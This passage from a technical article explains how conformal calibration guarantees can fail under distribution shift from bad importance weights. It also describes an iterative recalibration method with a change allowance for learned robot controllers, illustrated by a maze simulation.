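Suppose the estimated weights are wrong by 0.2 on average, and the false-acceptance rate varies between 0% and 10% from one prompt to another. The first term is then 0.2 × 5%, or one percentage point. That might be acceptable if the target is 10%, but it is ten times a target of 0.1%. The second term is zero as long as the definition of harm stays the same.

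Bad weights can be hard to notice. In an experiment on images of clothing, Lou and Luo estimated the weights with a classifier whose inputs were a model's predicted probabilities and summary measures of its uncertainty. The true error rate exceeded its target in 6.5% of trials, close to the intended 5%. When they left out the summary measures, the true error rate exceeded its target in 28.0% of trials. The estimated weights had become too even, so the effective sample size stayed high, at about 80% of the actual sample, and the unlabelled data did not reveal the problem either.

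If developers ignore the shift, more calibration data can make a method exceed its target more often. In another simulation, a method that assumed no shift exceeded its target in 28% of trials with 10 calibration points and in every trial with 250. The larger sample made the method's estimate more precise, but for the population before the shift. Developers can detect this error only with labels from the new population.

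### Carrying a guarantee forward with fresh data

When weights are too extreme or too uncertain, developers can return to collecting fresh data and limit how far each update moves the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers of robots and other physical systems. These controllers rely on a learned model of how the system moves and include a safety margin for the model's errors. Conformal calibration can set this margin, but a new margin changes the controller, which then takes the system to places where the model may have larger errors.

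In the simplest example, a system is safe while its position is at or above zero. The learned model has the effect of the controls backward, so it predicts that inputs that raise the position will lower it. The original controller happens to raise the position, and every run is safe. Engineers measure the model's error on these runs and design a new controller with a safety margin that covers the error in 90% of them. To satisfy this margin, the new controller applies strong inputs that the model predicts will raise the position, but they lower it. With suitable settings, the system leaves the safe region in every run.

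To prevent this, the researchers collect new runs under each controller and add an allowance for the next change. If q is the error bound measured under the current controller and r is its margin, the next margin must be at least

q + κ × |next margin − r|

where κ limits how much the model's error can grow per unit change in the margin. With r = 2.0, q = 2.3 and κ = 0.3, the next margin is 2.43. The allowance works like the guard in Performative Risk Control. The researchers prove that the margins settle close to a stable value if κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors stay bounded.

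The method was tested in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, using 200 new calibration runs per update. The target was for the model's error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. With one calibration at the start, it did so in 66.8%. Recalibrating after every update without an allowance raised this to 87.2%, and adding the allowance raised it to 99.8%. The robot avoided every obstacle under all three methods, including the two that missed the 90% target.

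The method depends on a reliable value of κ. The paper derives one from how smoothly the system and the controller behave, but this value grows exponentially with the length of a run. For long runs, the paper suggests estimating the underlying sensitivity from data, which adds another possible source of error to the guarantee.
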